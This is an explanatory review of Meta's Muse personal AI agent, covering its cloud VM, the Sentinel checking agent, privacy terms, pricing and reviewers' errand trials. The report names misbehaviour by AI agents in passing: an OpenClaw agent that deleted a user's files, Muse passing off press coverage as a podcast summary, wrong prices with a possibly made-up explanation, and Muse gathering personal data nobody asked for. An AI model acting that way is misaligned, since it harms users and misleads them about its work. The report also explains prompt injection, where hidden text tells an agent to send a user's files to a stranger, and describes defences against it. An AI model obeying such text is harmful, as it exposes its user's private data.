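# Reviews of Meta's Muse Agent, September 2026

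## What Muse is and how it acts on a person's accounts

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It reads a person's email and calendar, browses the web, makes phone calls and can buy things, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. It climbed the app store charts and drew many reviews, some delighted and some scornful. The reviews are hard to judge without knowing how the agent gets access to an inbox or completes a purchase, and what can stop it from doing so.

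### From answering to acting

TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), a guide to an episode of Mikah Sargent's programme *Hands-On AI*, distinguishes a chatbot, which explains how to do a task such as booking a restaurant table, from an agent, which does it. The guide adds that both use the same kind of language model, which produces text one small piece at a time. An agent can do more because the software around the model treats some of that text as instructions and carries them out, by opening a website, running a search, writing a file or starting a small program. The software then returns the result to the model, which writes the next instruction.

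The agent makes a plan, uses a tool and checks the result, then repeats these steps until it finishes the job or needs a decision from the person. It runs on a language model, so it can still make things up, and it may act on what it made up. For example, it may dial a false phone number that a chatbot would only display.

Muse runs on Muse Spark, a family of Meta language models. Meta trained them to use tools without worked examples, follow instructions over long jobs and coordinate several agents at once. Muse can hand parts of a task to helper agents and run jobs on a schedule.

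### One errand, from request to payment

Suppose a woman asks Muse to find the date and place of her cousin's wedding in her email, book a nearby hotel for that night, and send her sister the address. The steps in this invented example follow the published descriptions of the system.

Her message goes from the phone app to a computer in Meta's cloud that serves only her. Software there passes the request to the model, which writes a plan to search the mail, find and compare hotels, pay, and write to the sister. The plan can also draw on older conversations. Meta promises in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, that the agent will act on details a person mentioned only once, so a remark in spring about a bad knee might rule out a hotel without a lift.

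Muse reaches the inbox through a Connector, a link to another service that the user has switched on beforehand. Each Connector comes with detailed written instructions for getting the most out of that service. Tarek Sheasha, the Meta vice president who set out the safety design on launch day, calls these instructions skills in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Muse can also write its own Connectors for services that offer a programming interface. The user decides what Muse may do through each Connector. With permission to read mail but not send it, Muse could find the invitation but could not email the sister. Permissions can also be limited to one task, one transaction or a set period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

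If there is no Connector for the hotel, Muse uses a browser to search, open pages and fill in forms, and the user can watch it work. If the first hotel is full, the browser returns that result to the model, which tries another. Some websites don't allow this. Axios reported that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

Muse should stop at the payment page. It sends an approval request, which asks for the user's consent before a sensitive step, and waits for her answer. If she agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link issues a single-use card number (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*), so her real card details never reach the hotel's site. Muse then sends a second request before emailing her sister.

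TWiT's guide describes asking for consent to purchases as a fixed rule and asking before sending an email as a default. Users can choose an "Always ask" setting, which makes Muse check with them before every action in a connected app, and a separate web setting can make it check before visiting any site. Reviewers may therefore disagree about whether Muse is nagging or overconfident because they used different settings.

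Muse asks for approval before sensitive steps and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which defeats the purpose. Asking too rarely is also risky. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an agent built with OpenClaw, a competitor to Muse, deleted files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email.

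### The Muse Secure VM and Sentinel

Meta calls the computer in its cloud the Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine, or VM, is a software-based computer that shares physical hardware with others but behaves as a separate machine. Each VM runs the Linux operating system and stores one user's files and the data and credentials for every service they connect.

Each user's virtual machine (VM) has modest resources. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese article, reports two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage. These figures were observed on a machine in use, and Meta has not guaranteed them to everyone. They do not measure the model's capability, because the model runs elsewhere. XenoSpectrum adds that the browser can also run outside the VM in some cases, so Meta's phrase about a dedicated computer "with its own browser" is a little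 too simple. In *Muse's mission* (2026), the software developer Manton Reece points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also gives each user an 8-gigabyte server, though hardly anyone knows it.

Meta presents the protection inside the machine as the new part of Muse, and its design starts from an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. An attacker hides text in a web page or an email instructing an agent to ignore its user and send her files to a stranger. A model that reads the text may follow it as if the user had written it. An agent that handles private data, reads strangers' text and can send things out is an obvious target. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and then tried to limit the damage. He does not claim that training has solved the problem.

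Meta splits the VM in two. One part, the runtime cell, holds the agent's core software, the user's working files and every tool that Muse runs. It has its own file system and network interface. A program that gains full administrator rights inside the cell still has only an ordinary user's rights outside it, and the operating system blocks some of the cell's requests. The other part holds the credentials and the safety services. Meta keeps these out of the cell because the agent has to read untrusted material there, and an attacker who takes control of it should find little worth stealing.

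When a user types a password, the system stores it securely and fills it in when a website needs it, so the model never receives it. The Indian news site Mathrubhumi describes surrogate tokens that stand in for the real credentials. TWiT describes this protection more narrowly than Meta does, as covering passwords entered through Muse's secure login screen, which is a fair reason not to paste a password into the chat. Muse can still act in an account once it has logged in, so a misled agent could do harm in an open mailbox without knowing the password.

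Sentinel, a separate checking agent on the same VM, is meant to deal with that. It is isolated from Muse, and every exchange between Muse and the outside world goes through it. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse cannot switch Sentinel off or overrule it. A further set of models and classifiers inspects the traffic between Muse and its language model, looking for prompt injection among other things. In the wedding errand, a hidden instruction on a hotel page to forward the woman's mail would have to get past the model's training, then the classifiers, and then Sentinel when Muse tried to send the mail.

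This is Meta's account of its own product, and there is little outside evidence. On launch day, the company opened its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, to everyone. It offers up to $300,000 for a report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against a single user. These sums suggest that Meta takes prompt injection seriously and does not consider it solved. The technology site 404 Media has reported that Meta rushed to fix a "VM escape" shortly before launch. The flaw could have let a Muse user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Meta found it in time, but that is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because the rest of Muse's design depends on the virtual machine's isolation.

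These layers also don't ensure that Muse does the errand correctly. It could book a hotel for the wrong night without any data being stolen, and the booking would go through if the woman tapped "approve" without reading the date. Sheasha acknowledges that "Muse can and will still make mistakes." Most complaints from reviewers are likely to be about tasks that the agent had permission to do but did badly.

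### What Meta can see

Meta promises that no other person's agent can reach the data in a user's VM, and that it does not share the user's conversations or the VM's contents with its advertising systems. It also promises that users can view a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, disconnect a service at any time, and tell Muse to forget particular things.

Unless the user objects, Meta may train its models on their interactions with Muse, which TWiT notes includes information from connected services. Meta says it first removes certain identifying details, such as names and email addresses. Users can opt out under "Data controls", and Sargent keeps the setting off. A reviewer who connects a work inbox and keeps the default allows Meta to train on information from it, which they might not expect from the word "private". Whatever the setting, some data has to leave the VM because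 the model runs elsewhere. Sheasha describes this data as limited and says it is used to run the model and to let Meta monitor the system.

*Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (TechRepublic, 2026) relays a larger qualification from WIRED. Meta acknowledges that it is technically able to access the Muse Secure VM, though company policy forbids it to look at users' Muse data. That policy protects users only as long as Meta keeps it and its staff obey it, and users cannot check either. TechRepublic also raises Meta's history of privacy controversies, which will make some people slower to accept a policy in place of a technical barrier.

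Meta promised a Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine under a key only the user holds, so that not even Meta could get in. By announcing it, Meta in effect conceded that the existing version relies on policy to keep the company out. The Confidential VM did not seem to have been released by early December, so every September review covers the existing version.

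### Prices, availability and later changes

Muse is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). At launch it worked only in the United States, through apps for iPhone and Android, on the web at muse.ai, and in WhatsApp. By 15 October Meta had added Canada and a Mac app.

The basic service is free up to a usage limit, measured in Meta's own unit, the Muse token. Two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100, raise the limit. Paid plans still started at $20 in mid-October. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users.

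Muse carries no advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the company's Connect event in September that he expects to profit over time from a small fee on transactions. Reece, who quotes the remark, likes the move away from advertising, which rewards a company for holding people's attention, but thinks privacy matters even more with an agent. Readers of shopping reviews may want to keep in mind that Meta would earn money from such a fee when Muse buys something.

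The September verdicts may also be out of date, mainly because Meta has since released new models. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 six days before the agent, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported improvements to coding and to agents' tasks. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) then announced a new series on 12 October, which the company called its most capable yet and aimed at personal agents. Someone who opens Muse today may not be using the model that the first reviewers used, and a failure from September could be gone or replaced by a different one.

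Reports of Muse's phone calls need more caution than reports of its other actions, because 404 Media reported that Meta has tested having people in a call centre make the calls. It is not known how many users' calls were made this way, or whether any reviewer's were. A smooth call to a restaurant is therefore weaker evidence of what the software can do.

Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) describes Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device with a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that gives people another way to summon the agent. The device matters less to the September reviews because it reached people only around the start of December, after the reviewers had formed their views using the agent on phones and computers.

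### The range of verdicts

The warmest verdict on Muse, "blown away", is also the one that people most often credit to the wrong newspaper. It comes from the headline of *I gave my life over to Meta's AI agent* (2026), which the Malaysian daily The Star ran on 27 September. Eli Tan of The New York Times wrote the piece, and his paper had published it on 22 September, so the two appearances should be counted as one review. The Star's version has the word "Opinion" in front of the headline, although Tan was describing what Muse did with his own accounts.

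The Week's *Muse* (2026) should also be read with caution. On 5 October it called the agent "genuinely impressive", but it put the words in quotation marks and the magazine digests other outlets' coverage, so the praise probably comes from another publication. In *Meta's Amusing Muse* (2026), M.G. Siegler, a technology columnist who had spent months mocking Meta's AI efforts, gave his own opinion that Muse was "pretty great". He said that he meant the product and not the models beneath it, but he wondered whether Meta could keep people using it.

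Four days earlier, TechRadar had published the harshest of the well-known verdicts, Moore's (2026) opinion column *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, whose full headline ends with "designed by people who don't do real work". In October, after trying Muse on a set of jobs, Sargent took a position somewhere between the two camps. He would have Muse do research, write code and build small tools, but for now he would rather buy things and talk to people himself.

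## Errands in the first days: email, travel, shopping and food orders

The newsletter MBI Deep Dives, which analyses companies for investors, published *First Impression of Muse* on 9 September, the day after the launch. It is one of the first detailed trials of Muse. The author, also an investor, connected his own accounts and spent about a day giving Muse ordinary errands.

Muse can fail at errands like these when finding suitable options, getting correct facts about them, logging in to the service or paying. In this trial, Muse usually found options easily but then ran into an outdated fact or a login page. The author reports no completed payments, partly because he was only testing and stopped some purchases himself, so the trial shows little about how well Muse handles payment.

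### Email and research

The task he liked best was an email search. He has four Gmail accounts and can't always remember which one holds a particular message. For his taxes, he needed the exact date of his 2023 move from Ithaca to Sacramento, which would be on a flight ticket in one of those accounts. Muse can search all four at once, while Claude and ChatGPT had let him connect only one, and he thinks Gmail's own search is poor. He reports no failures, but he doesn't give the date Muse found or mention opening the ticket to check it.

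He also told Muse to sort his email at five every morning, pick out the messages that most needed a reply, and remind him if he had not answered by six in the evening. He had used the agent for only about a day, so he saw the morning run at most once. His test shows that Muse accepts a recurring task like this, but checking whether it picks the right emails would take weeks and require someone to read the ones it left out.

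Muse did worse with podcasts. He gave it a couple of episodes and asked for the main points, but it used web pages and press coverage instead of the conversations themselves. A less attentive user could easily have mistaken the answer for a summary of the episodes. He noticed, told Muse to go through the podcast properly, and asked for the ten most interesting direct quotations. Muse worked overnight and had them ready when he opened the app in the morning.

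Research for his work went more smoothly. He connected Quartr, a research service for investors, and asked for summaries from conferences that Citi and Goldman Sachs were holding. He admits that any chatbot can do that. He was more impressed by the news feed in Muse's app, which inferred his interests from his questions and kept adding stories about them.

### An Airbnb for eight adults

He tested Muse on travel, the example that Meta and most of its competitors like to show off, by asking it to find an Airbnb near Mendocino, in northern California, for eight adults from 26 to 31 December. Muse opened Airbnb in its browser, filled in the destination, dates and number of guests, and went through the results. The search worked, but Muse presented the results in a long block of text, and he doubted that many people would simply accept its suggestion. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has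 argued for some time that people booking travel need a more visual search than a chat can offer.

To see how far Muse would get, the author told it to take the first option. It worked through the booking until Airbnb asked for payment, which he refused because he did not want the house. Muse then told him that it could not have finished the booking anyway. Airbnb requires an account to book, and he had not given Muse his login details.

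The obstacle was therefore the login, and the payment went untested. Muse mentioned the missing account only after he had turned down a payment that Muse said would not have secured the house. Muse added that it could finish if he supplied his details, but he did not try this, so he could only call it possible in theory.

He then asked whether the same house was cheaper anywhere else. Muse found two other listings, but both were inactive, so the one search he ran didn't save him any money. He still considers such requests a real threat to Airbnb and other booking sites, because many owners list a property in several places and a user could give Muse a standing instruction to look for a lower price before every booking.

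### A jacket, a deodorant and dinner

Muse spent a couple of minutes looking for a winter jacket and returned a list. He accepted its suggestion and asked it to buy one from Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. Muse then told him that it had shown him the wrong prices and that the discount was no longer available. Again, the search worked but the data was wrong, although Muse corrected the price before he paid.

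Muse's message mentioned "a catalog search and wider web sweep", so he infers that the price came from a product feed, a file in which a shop lists its goods and prices for use elsewhere. He thinks it was most likely one of the feeds that retailers upload to Meta for advertisements and online shops. Retailers typically update these once a day or less often, so a sale could end before the feed changed.

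That is a reasonable guess, but he saw only a price and then a correction. Muse may also have made up its explanation. Meta promises users a record of Muse's actions, which might have settled the question, but he does not mention looking at it. The cause matters because a stale feed could produce wrong prices at many shops until Meta made Muse check the shop's own page first, whereas an outdated web page might have affected only this jacket.

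The next purchase, a men's deodorant from Amazon, came closer to success. He gave Muse his Amazon login, and it got as far as asking him to approve the payment. Then he noticed that the deodorant would arrive on 15 September, about a week later. He found a couple of options for the same product with two-day delivery in his own Amazon app, so he stopped Muse and ordered there.

Login worked this time, but Muse chose badly among the available options, or at least not as the reviewer would have. He doesn't suggest a cause or mention telling Muse that he was in a hurry. A person sent to buy deodorant without being told that might have made the same choice.

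He wanted a healthy dinner from Chipotle, which he would order through the delivery app DoorDash and pick up himself. Muse offered some options, and after some back and forth he chose a bowl with chicken and black beans. Muse then had to log in to DoorDash, and he told it to use his Google account. Google asked him to confirm that the login attempt was his, he did, and the process started again. He gave up after three rounds.

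This order failed at login, before Muse could reach the payment. He describes the loop but doesn't explain it. Google may have flagged the login because it came from an unfamiliar computer in Meta's cloud, but that would not explain why his confirmation had no effect. The fault could be with Muse, Google or DoorDash.

PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, had worse results in another trial from the first days, *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*. The site asked Muse to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a restaurant table through Resy. Muse completed none of these tasks. PYMNTS blames the setup more than the model's reasoning. Muse needed Amazon credentials before it could see past orders, and Gmail and the calendar each required a separate authorisation. The checkout did not go through either, even though Meta had set up payment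 through Link, Stripe's wallet, with Link's own purchase protection.

PYMNTS does not say exactly where each errand stopped. Resy's hostility to automated agents might explain the failed reservation, but not the failed pizza and toilet paper orders. The investor twice saw Muse reach the payment step, on Airbnb and on Amazon, but PYMNTS's experience suggests those purchases might not have gone through.

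### Speed, the weekly allowance and the author's interests

Before Muse, the investor had tried Instinct, a startup's personal agent that was still in private beta. At first he thought Muse was a good copy of it. Both work in WhatsApp and can connect several Gmail accounts, though Instinct also works in Apple's iMessage, where he saw no sign of Muse. After more time with Muse's own app, which has many more features than the WhatsApp version, he decided it was unfair to call Muse a clone.

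Instinct took an hour to reply to the same Airbnb request and eight minutes on the DoorDash request. He gives no exact times for Muse, but its speed struck him, and he thinks a startup probably can't afford as much computing power as Meta. He may be right, but he doesn't report repeating the requests, and a beta can be slow for other reasons. Muse's advantage was mainly speed, as he had found similar problems with errands in Instinct.

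All this used 81% of his weekly allowance in about a day. The free plan gives 100 million Muse tokens a week, so at that rate he would need 567 million a week, which is more than the 500 million in the $20 plan. He would have to buy the $100 plan, which gives 3 billion.

Alexandr Wang told Axios that free use would be enough for the vast majority, and that may still be true. People reviewing a new agent ask more of it in a day than they normally would, and the reviewer calls the free tier very generous. But he had also set up a job to run every morning, whether or not he opened the app. He doesn't say which tasks used the most tokens, so readers can't work out how many a quieter week would use.

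MBI Deep Dives ends by disclosing the author's portfolio so that readers can judge his possible biases, but only paying subscribers can see the list. Other readers can't tell whether he owns shares in Meta, or in Google, which he names as the main loser from Muse. Any such holdings would matter more for forecasts like that one than for his account of the errands. He also predicts that people who have connected all their accounts to one agent will be reluctant to start again with another, which would favour Meta for being early. The login loop he reports on DoorDash is more straightforward evidence, and it is unfavourable to Meta.

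### The Verge: useful and unsettling

The Verge, a technology news site, also tried Muse early on. Its reviewer turned the assistant into a purple cat and wanted to see how well it performed, given that Meta had previously put entertainment ahead of productivity. According to the review's headline, Muse works, but it "creeps me out".

According to a news aggregator's digest of AInauten's review, *Meta's Muse AI works and creeps me out*, shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked. That is better than PYMNTS's result on its three errands and roughly in line with the investor's experience of email. But "mostly" is the aggregator's word, and the digest does not list which purchases or bookings Muse completed. Judgments of success also depend on whether a reviewer accepts a good list of hotels or expects a confirmed reservation.

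According to AInauten, the reviewer was uneasy because Muse gathered far more personal information than expected, and did so on its own. The digest does not list the information or say where Muse found it. The source matters because a narrower permission could have kept out information from an inbox the reviewer had connected, but not information from the open web.

In either case, the complaint differs from the disputed claim that Muse read users' text messages without permission. An agent can disturb users even when it accesses only what they allowed. Someone who connects an email account to get help with a trip may not realise how much the account holds, including years of receipts, appointments and family news, until Muse brings it together.

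The same ability pleased the investor, who wanted Muse to go through four inboxes and work out when he had moved house. He had asked for that search, whereas The Verge's reviewer had apparently not asked for everything Muse assembled. The investor expected Muse to become more useful as it learned more about his life. AInauten advises people who want to share as little data as possible to check the permissions before they start, but says Muse is valuable for heavy users who already rely on Meta's services.

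### Amazon shuts Muse out

Nobody could fairly repeat the Amazon errands after the evening of Sunday 20 September, when Amazon began to block Muse from its shop. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon had asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse and Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a pop-up warning that access by an unauthorised AI agent broke the conditions they had accepted as customers.

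Those conditions require an agent to identify itself. According to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, ConductAtlas' summary of the rule, it must do so in its user agent string, a line of text that browsing software sends to every website it visits. The agent also must not imitate human behaviour or get around the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the shop. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and of showing people products without regard to their shopping history.

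Amazon also complained that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds a partial contradiction between the two companies' statements, but both could be true. Meta could store passwords without letting the model see them, and Amazon could object to the storage alone. Meta did not respond when several news organisations asked about the block.

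Amazon says the issue is consent. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, because sponsored products have little effect on an agent that goes straight to a particular item, such as a deodorant. TechSpot, drawing on Forbes, reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue.

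Besides blocking Muse, Amazon was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. On 21 September it also filed an amended complaint in its case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. The block therefore does not mean that Amazon found Muse unusually dangerous or bad at shopping.

Muse had been available for 12 days when Amazon blocked it, although Bode (2026), in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, wrote on 29 September that Amazon had done so "immediately". That delay is why the investor could get as far as paying for his deodorant. PYMNTS's order of toilet paper failed before the block, so the block can't explain that failure.

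The date of an Amazon test matters a great deal when comparing reviews. If a reviewer tried Amazon in the last week of September and failed, the cause was Amazon's decision, so the failure doesn't show what Muse could otherwise have done. Reviewers who switched to another shop were testing a different login page and checkout, so a smooth purchase there does not prove that Muse had improved since the first week.

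While the block lasts, the reviewer can't repeat the deodorant test with Meta's newer models, even if they are better at noticing delivery dates. Repeating the Patagonia, Airbnb and DoorDash errands would give a fairer comparison, if those sites still allow Muse and the reviewer gives it the same access as before.

### Does handing over an errand save time?

The investor's doubts about using Muse for Airbnb apply to other purchases too. He could accept whatever Muse suggested, which he thinks few people would do, or click through every option and judge for himself. He questioned whether the second approach would save much time over opening the Airbnb app.

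PYMNTS placed the same toilet paper order directly on Amazon in less than 30 seconds. It compared Muse to an intern who needs detailed instructions and supervision at every step, and concluded that the agent had added a layer of management to a trivial job. By contrast, *Meta wants you to trust Muse* (Kantra, 2026) sums up Meta's pitch as an agent that can book, negotiate and pay without constant supervision.

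The comparison is a little unfair to Muse. A regular customer opened an Amazon account and saved an address and a card long ago, so the 30 seconds don't include that work, while Muse had to be connected from scratch. Set-up mostly happens only once, but it can take many small purchases to recover the time. If connecting the accounts took ten minutes and each order then took 20 seconds to request and approve, Muse would save ten seconds per order. The user would recover the set-up time after 60 orders, if none of them went wrong.

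The objection is stronger the longer checking takes compared with the job itself. Searching four inboxes for a flight is tedious, but once Muse has found the ticket, the user can open it and read the date in a few seconds. Checking the Airbnb for eight people means looking at the photographs, the map and the reviews, which is most of the work of choosing one. The deodorant was a smaller example of the same problem, because the investor had to search Amazon himself to find out whether Muse had picked a good option, and by then he might as well place the order.

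Some of Muse's work is hard to check. A user who wants to know whether Muse missed an important email has to read the emails it passed over. If Muse reports that a house is not available for less elsewhere, the user has to search again to confirm it.

One reply is that people should judge the agent by how much of their attention it needs, rather than by how long it takes. Muse collected the podcast quotations while the investor was presumably asleep, and he would not have cared much whether it needed one hour or six. This argument works well for research and other jobs that run without help, but less well for purchases, where Muse may ask for a password, a login confirmation and then consent to pay. The DoorDash order needed his attention three times, and he still did not get dinner.

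People also don't check everything a human assistant does. They come to trust the assistant with small things, and a deodorant that arrives a few days late does little harm. Users could treat Muse the same way and save their attention for expensive or irreversible decisions. They could also give it standing instructions, such as always choosing the fastest delivery, so they have less to correct. A one-day trial left little time to try either idea, because this trust depends on a record of errands that went well.

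However, checking less can lead to the reflexive approval that Meta's executives warned about. The investor avoided a week's wait for his deodorant because he looked at the delivery date before approving the payment. That check would have mattered more if the agent had been about to book the wrong night or a non-refundable fare by mistake.

The investor also said that at least half the time he opens DoorDash without knowing what he wants, and decides by browsing. Even a fast agent can't take that over, because he has no decision to give it until he has looked around. He preferred to keep using the apps for hotels, deliveries and shopping, at least for now.

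The investor suspects that Meta and its competitors concentrate too much on errands that existing apps already handle well. He thinks the better opportunity is in tasks for which people have no good tool, as he had none for searching four inboxes at once. He said he would look for more such tasks and report back in a month. After its failed orders, PYMNTS came to a related view that Muse might do well at advising, for example by helping to plan a recipe, even though users could not yet rely on it to buy a pizza.

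## Reviews of the design: set-up, avatar and suggested tasks

PYMNTS and the investor behind MBI Deep Dives judged Muse mainly by whether it finished their errands. Muse did much better with other early reviewers, who cared more about whether someone who had never used an agent could start using this one and would want to come back to it. One of them, M.G. Siegler, called it "pretty great" on his site Spyglass on 16 September.

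Siegler had used Muse for eight days at most, though he says he used it quite a bit. He thinks several companies now have great models but good products are much rarer, especially among personal assistants, where most attempts have failed. He therefore likes Muse for its avatar, the tasks it suggests and how easy it is to give it personal data. He could be right about all three even if Muse often made mistakes when carrying out tasks.

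### Getting started

Muse grew out of an experiment with OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. Early in 2026 Nat Friedman, one of Meta's AI leaders, invited his colleague Mona Sarantakos to try it. Her husband found a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and she spent a weekend configuring the software and connecting her email, calendar and home automation, which few people would have had the patience to do. By Monday morning the agent had gathered the week's notices from her children's schools into a briefing, with very little instruction.

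Sarantakos, who became Muse's product lead, told this story on Lenny's Podcast in November. According to ifeng's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, she and her colleagues realised that a consumer version would have to be much safer and far simpler to set up. Siegler finds OpenClaw impressive in some ways, but says regular users were never going to buy a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, and run it as a server. Meta runs the computer for Muse, so the user just installs an app and types a message.

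Meta promised that Muse would have no learning curve. Karissa Bell tested it for a few days for the technology site Engadget and, in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, published on 12 September, found very little learning curve "to get started" (Bell, 2026). Her claim covers only getting started, and a person who learns to talk to Muse in a minute could still need weeks to find out which jobs to trust it with.

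She and PYMNTS can both be right, even though PYMNTS blamed its failed orders largely on set-up, because Muse can be easy to understand and still take work to connect to other accounts. PYMNTS began with an order that needed its Amazon login, a step that users can skip if they start by asking a question.

Mete Polat, a product designer who has worked at companies such as Netflix and Peloton, gives the most detailed praise of the interface. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026) complains that ChatGPT makes him choose between chat and work, between local and cloud projects, and among several other options before he can begin. Muse gives him one main chat, with no menu of models and no commands to memorise. The other parts of the app hold suggestions, goals and the things Muse has made for him. He thinks this makes it clear to people that they are dealing with a personal helper that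 has its own computer.

Polat does not think Muse can do anything new. He says that all its main components had existed in other agents for over a year, and that anyone willing to tinker could have had the same abilities six months earlier. But he argues that a good arrangement of old parts can matter more to most people than a new part, and the app's popularity supports him. Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, a hostile piece on Gizmodo, calls Muse a re-skinned version of OpenClaw and says Meta acquired OpenClaw earlier in the year. Siegler, however, writes that OpenClaw's founder apparently turned down an offer from Mark Zuckerberg and joined OpenAI.

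A simple start also has a drawback that these reviewers give little attention. Muse still has settings behind the single chat that limit what it may do, and one that stops Meta from training on a user's data. A newcomer who is up and running in a minute has probably not looked for them, so the defaults matter more in Muse than in a product that takes a weekend to configure.

None of these writers much resembled the newcomer they had in mind. Siegler writes about technology for a living, and Polat had spent a few years working on consumer agents. The closest to a beginner is Stephen Radochia of Android Authority, who says he was slow to warm to AI but now uses it daily. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) recommends that people who are just trying AI start with Muse. He felt no need to watch a video on how to phrase his requests, and he liked not facing an intimidating blank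 page. His experience is encouraging, but a better test would be to give the app to ten people who have never used a chatbot and watch where they get stuck.

### Knowing what to ask

An agent that can attempt almost anything gives a new user no obvious place to begin, unlike a calendar app, whose purpose is clear as soon as it opens. Siegler thinks Meta's best answer to this problem is Ideas, one of the main areas of the app, which lists things the user could ask Muse to do.

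The list changes constantly. Siegler infers from what he saw that Muse starts with general suggestions and adjusts them to the user's chats and connected services, though the feature may not work exactly this way. If he is right, a person who connects nothing would get fairly generic ideas, and the tab would become more useful as Muse gained access to more of that person's life.

Siegler calls connections the real key to the service. Meta already has years of data about many users from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and logging in with a Meta account makes it available to Muse with a tap. On an iPhone, Muse can also connect to the calendar, contacts, reminders, health data and home devices. Google's main services require one more authorisation, and Muse also supports Outlook. The main gap is Apple's Messages, which Siegler assumes Apple does not want Meta to access. He thinks Meta can manage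 without it because it owns Messenger and WhatsApp.

A startup would find this hard to copy. It could design an equally good list of suggestions, but it would have no history for its new users. However, the same data made Jonathan Bell uneasy when he tried Muse for the design magazine Wallpaper\* in November. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, Bell (2026) writes that Muse has no purpose at all until users give it access to their inbox, calendar, social accounts and even some banking and shopping services. That is too strong, since Muse can research a question without any of them. He and Siegler agree that the agent becomes much more useful when it knows a lot about its user, but they disagree about whether Meta should be the company that has this information.

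Jonathan Bell also reports a general view that Muse will readily create busywork around tasks that did not exist before. He presents this as the consensus rather than as something that happened to him, so it is weak evidence of how often it occurs. Still, it is a plausible risk for a product with a tab full of suggestions. Suppose a man opens Ideas with nothing in mind and lets Muse draw up a plan for reorganising his garage. The suggestion helps him if he has wanted to do that for years. Otherwise, he spends part of his evening reading a plan, and perhaps approving some shelves, for a job he hadn't wanted to do.

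Reviewers also disagreed about the news feed, which also shows users material they didn't ask for. It impressed the investor, but Polat considers it redundant. He approves of the space for ideas, so he doesn't object to suggestions in general.

Sarantakos's experience suggests that it is hard to predict what people will want from an agent. She had expected the main uses to be personal productivity, health and personal finance. She was surprised when Meta's internal testers, and then a wider public, used the agent for shopping. Shopping became one of the most important uses, and it was also where the first-day trials went worst.

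She also describes meeting the parents of her children's friends, who had all seen advertisements for Muse but did not know what they would do with it. One mother showed the others what she used it for on her phone, and two people downloaded the app on the spot. This anecdote comes from the person in charge of the product, and downloading the app does not mean they went on to use it regularly. Still, it is some of the only evidence about people outside the technology business. It suggests that a list of ideas inside the app cannot help people who see no reason to install it, though a friend's example did help here.

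### The avatar

Muse appears as a small furry creature called Jolly unless the user changes it. Alex Cornell, the lead designer, made it for the first prototype by giving an image generator a simple prompt, and named it after a nickname for his daughter. It was asleep when the app opened and slowly woke up. Sarantakos says the team assumed someone in marketing would eventually replace it with a logo. Instead, they gave it headphones and animations, and decided to let users make their own avatars. By the time they seriously discussed replacing it, about a week before the launch, they had built so much around the creature that it was hard to remove. Zuckerberg liked it and wanted to keep it.

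The reasoning was that people do not want to look at a corporate logo while talking to something so personal. Sarantakos wanted Meta to stay in the background and users to feel that Muse belonged to them. She also chose chat bubbles so that using Muse would feel like messaging a real person, or at least something with its own identity.

The approach worked on Siegler, who named his Muse Moneypenny, after the secretary in the James Bond stories. He admits that treating AI as a person is controversial, but he finds it natural when handing over and discussing tasks. He also likes being able to see from the avatar's movements when Muse is thinking or working. Microsoft had tried a cute character for its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has "pets". Siegler thinks the idea makes more sense for an assistant that stays with a person over time than for a chatbot. Polat found the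 personalisation gimmicky and unnecessary, though he said he is not a typical user. Some people clearly enjoy it, and he shows one Muse that its owner had turned into a green furry creature with glasses and another made of three fluffy creatures sharing a trench coat.

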